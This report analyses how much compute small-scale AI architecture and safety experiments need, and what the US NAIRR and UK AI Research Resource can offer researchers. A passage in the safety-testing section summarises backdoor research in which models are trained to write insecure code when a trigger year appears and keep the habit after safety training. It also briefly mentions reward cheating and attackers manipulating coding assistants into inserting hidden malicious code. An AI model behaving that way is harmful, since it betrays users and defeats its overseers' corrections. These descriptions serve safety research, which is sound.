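Very small models take less compute to train, but finding good settings for them takes more runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with randomly chosen settings and checked how many came close to the best achievable result. About 8% did at four million parameters and 28% at 134 million. When they tried only four or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable curve of loss against size. With 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and an accurate one took 256. A model with four million parameters trains in under an hour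 on one GPU, so many university groups could afford this many runs. Few researchers do nearly that many, which may be why small tests have a poor reputation.

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said that such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. A public computing allocation that covers only the training run in a project's final paper would leave out most of what a company would expect to spend.

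### Innovations that needed little compute

Many ideas in today's models nevertheless started with small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied whether legal limits on compute would slow AI progress, but the results are just as useful for judging how much compute outsiders need. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

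Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, including the experiments in which its inventors removed parts to see what mattered. One H100 could do the same arithmetic in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed many GPUs at once.

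Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, which was on the order of 10^21 FLOP, or a thousand H100-hours. If this were still typical, public programmes would have little trouble supporting the experimental stage.

But the requirements are rising quickly. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.1. Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, enough to keep about 1,000 H100s busy for a month. Working backwards at the same rate gives about 1.6 × 10^23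 FLOP for 2026, close to the compute needed to train a model with eight billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. The two newest architectural changes on Barnett's list, both from DeepSeek, each took more than 10^23 FLOP.

These figures could understate or overstate the compute outsiders need. They leave out unpublished failed experiments and much of the later work showing that an innovation still helped in larger models, so Barnett treats them as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. But researchers may have needed less than these figures, because people with a large cluster tend to use it. Someone with a tenth of the chips might have learned the same thing from smaller models, or dropped weak ideas sooner.

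The choice of innovations matters more for this subject because every item on the list is part of a successful transformer or helps people train one. The list therefore provides no evidence about designs meant to replace the transformer. Only seven of the 36 innovations came from universities, and only one of those changed the architecture. It keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size with less computation than earlier methods. Cheap experiments have clearly been enough to find improvements to the transformer, but it is less clear that they would be enough to find its successor.

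### Designs whose advantage grows with compute

The usual way to express an advantage in efficiency is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute, the gain is three. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat this gain as a function of compute, because it may differ between small and large runs:

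f(C) = C ÷ (compute the new method needs to match the old method trained with C)

One small test is enough to measure f if f is three at every compute budget C. If f changes with C, the method is scale-dependent, and a small test measures f only at small budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that many language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The models were tiny, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are GPUs two generations older than the H100.

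Gundlach and colleagues measured loss above an estimated floor, since no model can predict text perfectly and reach zero loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of that floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. They extended the trend to the compute used for notable models in 2017 and estimated that the transformer's advantage would be about 77-fold.

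The reason is that the two curves fall at different rates. Above the floor, the transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^-0.093 and the LSTM's to C^-0.067. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute gives:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

With the same arithmetic, a design could lose a small test and win a large one. Imagine a new architecture that needs twice as much compute as the transformer at 10^18 FLOP, a run that takes less than an hour on one H100. Most researchers would drop it. If its gain grew as C^0.28, it would draw level at about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, be 1.8 times as efficient at 10^20 and 24 times as efficient at 10^24. A design with the opposite trend could look twice as good in the small test and be 24 times worse at 10^24. (The starting points are invented, and only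 the growth rate comes from the experiment.)

The transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 can do in a few seconds. A small test would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage, but it would still have shown that it was the better design. The comparison shows that the size of an advantage can change a great deal with scale. It doesn't show whether many good designs start out behind, which is hard to find out because researchers rarely scale up a design that has lost a small test.

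The large gains are also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered gave a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction and held the measured losses fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. Similarly, with the right settings, a simple training method called SGD turned out to be almost as good for transformers as the standard one, though researchers had long considered it much worse.

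Most improvements since 2017 do not seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer without several later refinements, and its loss fell with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one's. Small tests should therefore work reasonably well for refinements and less well for new architectures, although Gundlach and colleagues base this on a single change of architecture. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, adds mixture-of-experts models as another likely case of an improvement that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that these models have a constant twofold advantage over dense ones, but Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage keeps growing with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating it at seven times at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20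 times at 10^20.

Industry has made at least one expensive mistake by trusting small models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan concluded that, as computing budgets grow, developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data. Companies followed this advice and trained very large models on too little text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Researchers later traced much of the disagreement to methodological details that distort results more for small models than for large ones. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two approaches give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger ones. At the scale of 2023 models, the newer approach reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7.

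### Predicting large models from small ones

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid such mistakes without paying for large runs. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one changed with size. Testing at one size is therefore unreliable, and the obvious remedy is to test at several sizes and extrapolate the results to larger models.

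Michael Poli and colleagues tried a cheaper approach in 2024. They tested candidate architectures on small artificial tasks, such as recalling an item from earlier in a sequence or compressing the sequence. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that scores on the tasks correlated with how well the architectures predicted real text. The tasks cost almost nothing to run, so they are a good way to discard designs that lack some basic ability, but they work only for abilities that somebody has thought to turn into a task.

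Curves fitted to small runs can predict the loss of somewhat larger ones quite accurately. Wang and colleagues fitted their curves to runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, then trained four larger models with up to about ten times as much compute. All four predictions were within 0.5% of the measured loss. In the same runs, 3.3 times as much compute lowered the loss by just under 5%, so a 0.5% error in loss corresponds to a difference of about 13% in compute. That is accurate enough to confirm that a design is twice as efficient at ten times the compute, but not that it is 10% more efficient. The error rose to 1.5% for a different kind of run, in which the baseline had a billion parameters and was trained on far more text per parameter.

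Predictions soon become unreliable as the gap in size between the tested models and the target model grows. Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves to different samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because each sample implied a different floor for the loss. At very large scale, most of the remaining difference between two designs comes from their estimated floors, which are hard to estimate from small models.

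Lourie and colleagues tested their methods on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its internal signals at a steady size. The original design put them after each main step ("post-norm"), and nearly all later models put them before ("pre-norm"). The study trained about 1,500 models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute rises with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The whole study used about as much compute as five runs at a billion.

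Pre-norm performed better at the sizes the researchers tested and was easier to tune. When they let each design have its own floor, the curves implied that post-norm would overtake it at some larger size. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because they trusted the curves most near the data, and because a design that people can't tune is worse in practice whatever its potential. This reasoning is sensible, but they already knew the answer, and with a new design the same evidence could support either conclusion.

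Choices about data may be even less predictable than choices about architecture. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to train a model on the same text when text is scarce. In models with 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 was clearly better. Forethought cites a similar result for data filtering, which helps when compute is scarce but eventually does harm as compute grows.

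This is a particular problem for Scientist AI. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if their architectures differ. They warn that this relationship no longer holds when the data changes. Scientist AI depends on rewritten data, so its developers could not show that it works by comparing its loss with an ordinary model's. They would have to train models large enough to do useful tasks and compare their performance on those tasks.

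### The model size that safety tests need

Models with different architectures can differ in alignability even when they learn from the same data and reach the same loss, so researchers have to test alignability directly rather than infer it from loss. The size of model they need depends on which safety property they are testing.

Readable structure is the property that takes the least computing power to study. Gao and colleagues needed only small models for their work on circuits, and a university group can train many models of that size. But Gao's team had trouble keeping larger models interpretable, so a readable small model is weak evidence that a large one will be readable too. Researchers would need to measure readability at several sizes and look at the trend, as they do with loss.

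Tests of how a model treats its users require a model that can answer questions. For instance, researchers can't tell whether a model is misleading people about an answer if it couldn't have answered correctly. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a billion parameters is close to the minimum. After 150 billion tokens, their Qwen3.5 baseline scored 26.5% on school science questions, most with four options, which is barely better than guessing. A further 10 billion tokens of different text raised the score to 67%.

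The test's format also affects the score. Before the extra training, the same model scored 78 out of 100 on reading-comprehension questions when it had to write out the answers, but only 26 when it had to pick one from a list. Evidently it could read the passages but had not yet learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. A safety test in the wrong format could likewise make a model look harmless, or a new design look useless, when it isn't.

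Researchers can also deliberately train a harmful habit into a model to study it, and for some habits a small model is enough. In 2025 one group trained models on bad advice about narrow subjects such as medicine, and even a model with half a billion parameters sometimes gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Other results depend on the model's size. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave a certain year, then tried to remove the habit with standard safety training. The habit persisted most in the largest models. A design that made such habits easy to remove at one billion parameters might help much less at 70 billion.

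Most safety researchers avoid the cost of pre-training by downloading an open transformer. A newly invented architecture has no capable open model to download, so its inventors would have to train one before the first safety test. That would take around 1,000 GPU-hours for a model with one billion parameters and good settings, and between 5,400 and 120,000 for one with eight billion. The safety test may need very little computing by comparison, so a grant that is generous for research on existing models can be too small for research on new architectures.

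The hardest properties to test are those that appear when a model learns from rewards or works on long tasks by itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success, so it does nothing for a model that never succeeds. Forethought thinks the form used for reasoning models probably works very badly, or not at all, below a certain model size, but it found no conclusive evidence of where that limit lies. Researchers can't use a model that is too small to learn from rewards to test whether a design prevents a capable system from cheating to get them. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would probably be enough for many such tests, but training it takes 4.4 million GPU-hours before any reinforcement learning begins.

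A reassuring result from a small model may not hold for larger ones, either. As models grow, performance on particular tasks changes much less regularly than loss does. Some abilities appear suddenly, and some scores get worse before they get better. In an earlier study that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Safety properties could easily be as irregular. If so, a company that adopted a promising design would have to repeat the tests on each larger model it trained.

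## The United States: the National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a partnership. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. Federal computing centres set aside time on machines they already operate, and companies donate cloud credits, software and access to their models.

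### From task force to operations center

A federal task force started planning the resource in 2020 and published its recommendations in January 2023. NSF launched a two-year pilot in January 2024 to meet a requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI, as MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First-Round Access to NAIRR Pilot* reported. Congress was then considering a bill to establish the resource at full scale, according to the AI Alliance, an industry group with members in the pilot.

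President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the new administration kept the programme. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an operations center to make the resource permanent. NSF cited the plan that September in its call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The plan does not guarantee money in later years, and NSF made continued funding depend on its priorities, the center's performance and the money available.

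On 1 September 2026, eight months after the pilot was due to end, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). The award is $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*), the most NSF had offered. That averages $7 million a year for a national website, user support, training and coordination with partners. In 2025 NSF counted 14 other federal agencies and 28 private organisations among the partners.

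None of the $35 million can go to hardware for researchers or to research projects. Other budgets fund the compute, and NSF's announcement of the center gives no yearly budget for the resource as a whole.

### Capacity and allocation in 2024

The most detailed estimate of the pilot's compute comes from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In 2024 its researchers added up the peak speeds of the six computing resources that the pilot started with. These had about 29,000 GPUs, 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised AI systems. The total came to 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, which CSET equated with about 5,000 H100s. (That conversion implies a slower version of the H100. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the total is about 3,800.)

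The researchers then calculated how much of this capacity the pilot had awarded to AI projects. Supercomputing centres often award time in node-hours, where a node is one server, usually with several GPUs. For each machine the calculation was:

allocated FLOP = (peak speed ÷ number of nodes) × node-hours awarded × 3,600

For machines that award GPU-hours, the number of GPUs replaces the number of nodes. Together, the projects had about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. CSET left out 750,000 of these because the pilot had not assigned them to a particular machine, and the rest came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, the six resources could have done that much work in under ten days, which is less than 3% of their annual capacity.

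The gap is so large partly because the pilot was only months old, and partly because most of its capacity was on general-purpose supercomputers that scientists were already using for simulations and other work. In *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, TACC's director, Stanzione (2026), reports that the center's machines are effectively 100% used all year round. Users submit 477 jobs an hour to its four largest systems, and their most common complaint is the wait. AI projects therefore take machine time away from other projects.

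TACC also limits each job to 48 hours. Training a model with eight billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens would take about eight days on all 608 GPUs of Vista, TACC's main AI machine before 2026. Researchers would have to split the run into at least four jobs, save the model at the end of each one and return to the queue.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of the capacity in CSET's total. The next two machines, Frontera and Delta, supplied about 4.5% and 4%. The pilot had only a limited part of Summit's running time, and Oak Ridge expected to retire the machine in October 2024. Applicants for Summit also needed a project large enough to use at least a fifth of it. The other resources together were equivalent to only about 600 H100s by CSET's conversion.

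CSET also compared the pilot with company training runs. The allocated compute might have been enough to train GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, but not GPT-4. Training GPT-4 on the pilot's full capacity would have taken about 64 days, compared with the 95 days OpenAI is thought to have needed. Both comparisons assume that every chip runs at its peak and that one project uses all the compute. The figure of 3.77 exaFLOPS is still cited, for instance in Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), which attributes it to NSF, but most of that capacity came from Summit.

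### Machines added since 2024

The awards that CSET counted were equivalent to about 890,000 H100-hours at full speed. Voltage Park, a cloud company, has since pledged one million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). But donations can stop. By January 2026 the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause, while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still taking part, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

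Dahan and colleagues also list the federally supported machines. Five of them have 1,360 H100-class GPUs in total, and others have about 900 A100s, equivalent to roughly another 300 H100s. Together, these machines have less than half the peak speed of the 2024 line-up, though the newer chips suit AI work much better than Summit's did.

The list includes some alternatives to GPUs. Argonne National Laboratory offers chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, and San Diego has 336 Intel Gaudi chips. If Sara Hooker is right about the hardware lottery, these chips are worth having, because a design that runs badly on a GPU might run better on one of them. But their makers designed them mainly for neural networks, so they widen the choice only somewhat.

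The largest addition is Horizon, a new supercomputer at TACC. NSF plans to award nearly half a billion dollars for it, according to The Daily Texan's *NSF awards University nearly half million dollars to contribute to supercomputer project* (2026). TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reports that Horizon's 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs were running by July 2026. Early users gained access on 17 November.

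TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) gives the machine's speed for AI as 20 exaFLOPS. This figure probably relies on a feature that doubles a chip's speed when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. CSET excluded that feature from its estimate. Without it, Horizon does about 10 exaFLOPS, equal to 10,000 H100s and about six times as much as all the H100s and A100s on the January list. Horizon and those chips together still come to less than 0.1% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's AI compute.

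NAIRR users will get only part of Horizon and Nexus, which serve every field of science. Georgia Tech opened Nexus in October 2026 with $20 million from NSF. At least 90% of Nexus's time will go to researchers around the country through ACCESS, NSF's general programme for sharing supercomputers, and the machine will also contribute to NAIRR. Georgia Tech (2026) gives the example of a Duke University team that simulates blood flow down to single cells.

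In August 2026 NSF announced a further $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, partnerships of state and local governments, universities, companies and charities that will expand access to compute and train people to use it. The programme may add less compute than its budget suggests. According to Granted, a company that sells help with grant applications, NSF plans about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million and expects the partners to bring their own machines or cloud services. Proposals were due on 4 November, so the hubs have not yet supplied anything.

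In the online summary of their 2026 study for NSF, *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, the National Academies note that the number of researchers who rely on such machines and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

### How researchers get compute

Researchers and teachers at US universities, non-profits and government bodies can apply to NAIRR, as can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Only a few machines are restricted to US citizens. An applicant writes up to three pages on the research, the compute it needs and the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in rounds held roughly monthly. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines and may change the amount of compute. Applicants hear back within three months. Those who succeed have 12 months to use the award and must make their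 results public.

Every organisation that supplies resources, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee. A researcher with an idea for a rival design may not want the companies to read about it. Applicants who need only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners.

The reviewers look for a project that is ready to start, likely to make progress soon and technically feasible, and they want a detailed calculation of the compute it needs. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows prospective applicants a request that the presenters rate as excellent. The request is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on San Diego's Gaudi chips, for 200 training runs. The applicants based the amount on a model they had already trained, which took about 500 hours on an A100.

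Someone with a new architecture has no such record. Common reasons for rejection, according to the same presentation, include a lack of experience at similar scale and a failure to show that a method has scientific merit or has already been reviewed. NAIRR has since partly solved this problem by adding start-up awards, which last up to three months. Applicants need only fill in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and review takes at most two weeks. A team could use a start-up award to measure how fast its design trains and then apply for a full award.

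NAIRR does not pay salaries. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants should already have funding for the research itself. Such funding has been less reliable since NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that some of the terminated grants concerned AI. A researcher who loses a grant may still qualify for GPUs but have nobody to run the experiments.

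### Typical and largest awards

NAIRR's 2024 rules set no upper limit on requests, and awards vary widely. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on TACC's Lonestar system, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reported receiving 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta for work on vision models.

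The largest awards have come through "deep partnerships", in which a supplier works closely with a few selected teams. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to three teams as much as $3.5 million each in cloud credits, according to University of Central Florida's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). At $3 per H100-hour, an award of $3.5 million would buy about 1.2 million hours, though large cloud companies often charge more. Microsoft chose the topics, which were drug discovery, new materials and chip design, so a team with a safer kind of language model would have had no topic to apply under.

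Horizon's own "leadership" awards are of similar size. TACC's *LCCF Allocations* lists awards of 125,000 to 500,000 units for six months, where one unit is an hour on two Blackwell GPUs. The table converts these and some smaller awards into H100-hours, counting an A100 as a third of an H100 and a Blackwell as 2.5 H100s. It includes the 2026 AI awards at NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in California.

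| Award | Size | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| NERSC, AI for science | up to 10,000 hours on nodes with four A100s | 13,000 |
| NAIRR, vision models on Delta | 50,000 GPU-hours | 17,000 (if all on A100s) |
| Horizon, smallest leadership award | 125,000 units | 625,000 |
| NAIRR, Microsoft partnership | $3.5 million in credits | 1.2 million |
| Horizon, largest leadership award | 500,000 units | 2.5 million |

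A thorough test of an unfamiliar architecture at one billion parameters takes about 20,000 H100-hours, so the Delta award would nearly cover it. If the design needed 100 times as much compute as a transformer, the test would take about two million H100-hours, and only the largest Horizon award would be enough. None of these awards would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.4 million H100-hours.

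Horizon's leadership awards are also hard to win with an untried idea. Applicants need current peer-reviewed funding and must show that they are ready to use the machine and need one of its size. Reviewers consider how efficiently the project will use the machine, which could count against a design that runs poorly on GPUs.

The Department of Energy has offered very large allocations for much longer. Its INCITE programme, which began in 2003, holds an annual competition for time on the department's leading supercomputers. In *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), the department directed researchers who wanted its newest machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne to INCITE. These exascale computers can do more than 10^18 high-precision operations a second, and researchers have trained a large language model on one of them, Frontier.

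INCITE covers all of science, so AI proposals compete with simulations in fields ranging from fusion to climate. Some teams hold awards from both INCITE and NAIRR. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes one such team that planned to develop a transformer for data that varies over space and time, with an architecture and training method meant to use less compute. Its awards show that these programmes can support work on architecture when it serves a scientific purpose.

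### From trustworthy AI to AI for science

NAIRR began with safety as its first priority. The NAIRR Pilot's call that opened in January 2024 sought projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as making models easier to interpret and assuring that they align with societal values and obey safety guarantees. Health, the environment and education were secondary. Work on the safer designs discussed earlier would have fitted this call well, although projects had to finish within six months.

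That emphasis lasted only for the first call. When applications reopened in May 2024, there were 13 focus areas, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. They included "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as well as cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing. Biden was still president, so the change of administration does not explain this first shift.

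By September 2025 the list had shrunk to six areas and no longer included the word "safety". The nearest equivalent was part of an item on AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The other items covered automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and training. The list was the same in January 2026. Bruch also quotes the operations center's deputy director as saying that it specifically aligns with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI.

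Interpretability is still an official goal, and an applicant could present a new architecture as an open-source model or method. But a reviewer who follows these goals has no particular reason to prefer a design that would be easier to make safe over a model that finds new materials.

### What the projects study

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. Announcements by NSF, Oak Ridge and three universities describe 12 of them clearly enough for a rough count. A project counts as safety research if its main question concerns a model's security, truthfulness, reliability or internal workings, and as architecture research if it designs a new architecture or trains a model that isn't a standard transformer.

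Four of the 12 are about safety and two are about architecture. The other six apply or evaluate AI in areas such as pest identification, cancer treatment, protein research and spatial reasoning. None of the 12 tests whether a different architecture would be safer.

Press offices choose projects that make good stories, so these are not a random sample. Even if a random sample of 12 contained none, the true share could plausibly be as high as one in five. The pilot publishes the title and abstract of every project, so someone could repeat the count for all 800 and get a much better answer.

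The safety projects mostly study models that already exist. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, will let researchers across the country examine the computations inside large language models. It runs on DeltaAI, one of the pilot's H100 machines. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output appeared normal. The other two projects study the truthfulness of question-answering systems, at Virginia Tech (2024), and the reliability of compressed language models, at the University of Utah.

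One of the two architecture projects is Oak Ridge's transformer for scientific data. The other, which UCSF (2024) announced among the first 35 awards, comes closer to an alternative design. Madhumita Sushil, a researcher at UCSF, proposed to pre-train a Mamba model on de-identified hospital notes and on other medical records collected over time. Mamba is built from state-space layers, which suit long records. A good result would be evidence that Mamba works in medicine, but would not show whether it is easier to inspect or correct than a transformer.

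## The United Kingdom: Isambard-AI, Dawn and the AI Research Resource

The British government bought supercomputers specifically for AI, whereas NAIRR mostly borrows time on machines that serve many sciences. Britain's AI Research Resource opened in July 2025 with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, which researchers and small companies could use for free. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, runs most of the competitions for time on them.

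### The machines and their capacity

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. It cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Dawn was much smaller, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a ministerial answer with chip counts for three dates. In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn had about 400 chips for early users. By July 2025 both machines had all their chips, and the counts were the same in April 2026.

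Isambard-AI and Dawn fell in a ranking of the world's supercomputers as other countries kept building. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that Isambard-AI ranked 11th and Dawn 92nd in November 2025, but 15th and 117th a year later. The ranking is based on speed at high-precision arithmetic, which simulations need and AI mostly doesn't, so it is only a rough guide to a machine's value for AI.

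In June 2026 Cambridge replaced Dawn with Zenith, which uses AMD chips. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) reports that the government put £36 million into the upgrade and expected it to increase Cambridge's AI capacity sixfold. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the wider range of hardware because it makes the country less dependent on one type of technology. But this wider range does little about the hardware lottery, since Nvidia, Intel and AMD all design their AI chips to multiply matrices quickly.

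Isambard-AI's yearly supply is easy to estimate:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours

47.7 million GPU-hours × 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The second line assumes that jobs reach 40% of the chips' peak speed. The total is still an upper limit, because it does not subtract maintenance or idle time between jobs. It would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens about 11 times a year. Training one 2026 frontier model would occupy the whole machine for almost 15 years.

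In January 2025 the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed over £1 billion to this. That looks like roughly enough money. If all chips count equally, the two original machines had 6,472, so the expansion needs the equivalent of about 123,000 more, and the budget allows about £8,000 for each. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip, but Zenith apparently supplies six times Dawn's capacity for £36 million, or about £6,000 for the equivalent of one chip. The £36 million may leave out buildings, staff and electricity. By the same rough count, Zenith has raised the total only 1.8-fold, so most of the expansion is still to come.

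Even a twentyfold expansion over five years would be slower than the industry's growth. The resource would grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, while Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute grows by a factor of 3.3. If both rates held until 2030, the resource's share of the world's AI compute would fall to about a twentieth of its starting level.

### The size of experiment each route permits

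Researchers and companies apply for time through several routes. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets the limits for three of them, called Gateway, Rapid Access and Innovator. The much larger awards in the table come from the government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. The FLOP estimates are for the largest award on Isambard-AI at 40% of peak speed.

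| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time allowed | Maximum FLOP | An experiment that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 1.4 × 10^22 | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens |
| Rapid Access (smaller companies only) | up to 20,000 | 3 months | 2.9 × 10^22 | thorough test of a new architecture at 1 billion parameters |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 2.2 × 10^23 | 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens |
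| Open call, 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 2 × 10^24 | 70 billion parameters, 4.8 trillion tokens |

Gateway is for people who are new to AI supercomputers or want to try out an algorithm, including a novel one. Its 10,000 GPU hours would keep four or five GPUs busy for three months, which is about as many GPUs as the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had. The award is enough for ArchSpace's most thorough comparison of small models.

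The next step for a promising architecture is a thorough test at one billion parameters, which takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. That is twice Gateway's limit and less than half of Innovator's minimum. Rapid Access offers that amount, but only to small and medium-sized companies developing products. An academic would have to design a larger project, perhaps by testing several related architectures at once, and wait for a call to open. Innovator and the open call are closed, so Gateway is the only one of these four routes still open to academics.

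An Innovator award allows much more interesting experiments. Its limit of 120,000 GPU-hours is enough to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, which should be capable enough for many safety tests. If the trend in Barnett's study has continued, the typical innovation in pre-training now takes about 110,000 GPU-hours, so Innovator's limit is about right for 2026. By 2028 the typical innovation would take about 700,000, and only awards as large as those in the open call would be enough.

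The largest open-call award would cover 11 of those eight-billion-parameter runs, enough to compare several designs with a transformer and repeat the most important results. For a design that needs 100 times as much compute as a transformer, the thorough billion-parameter test takes about two million GPU-hours, which is more than the award provides.

Few projects can get an award that large. The open call offered about eight million GPU-hours, or 17% of Isambard-AI's yearly supply. That could support 160 projects at the minimum size but only five at the maximum. Innovator offered two million GPU-hours across both machines, enough for 13 projects at its upper limit.

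Innovator also releases its awards in stages. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, applicants should already have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. If they haven't, the first month is a trial, and they receive the remaining hours only after showing that their project is feasible and can run at scale. This suits new designs better than NAIRR's requirement for a record at similar scale, because a team can build its record on the machine. But UKRI's example of proof is that the project has used at least 10,000 GPU-hours, which is poor evidence that a design works, especially one meant to save compute.

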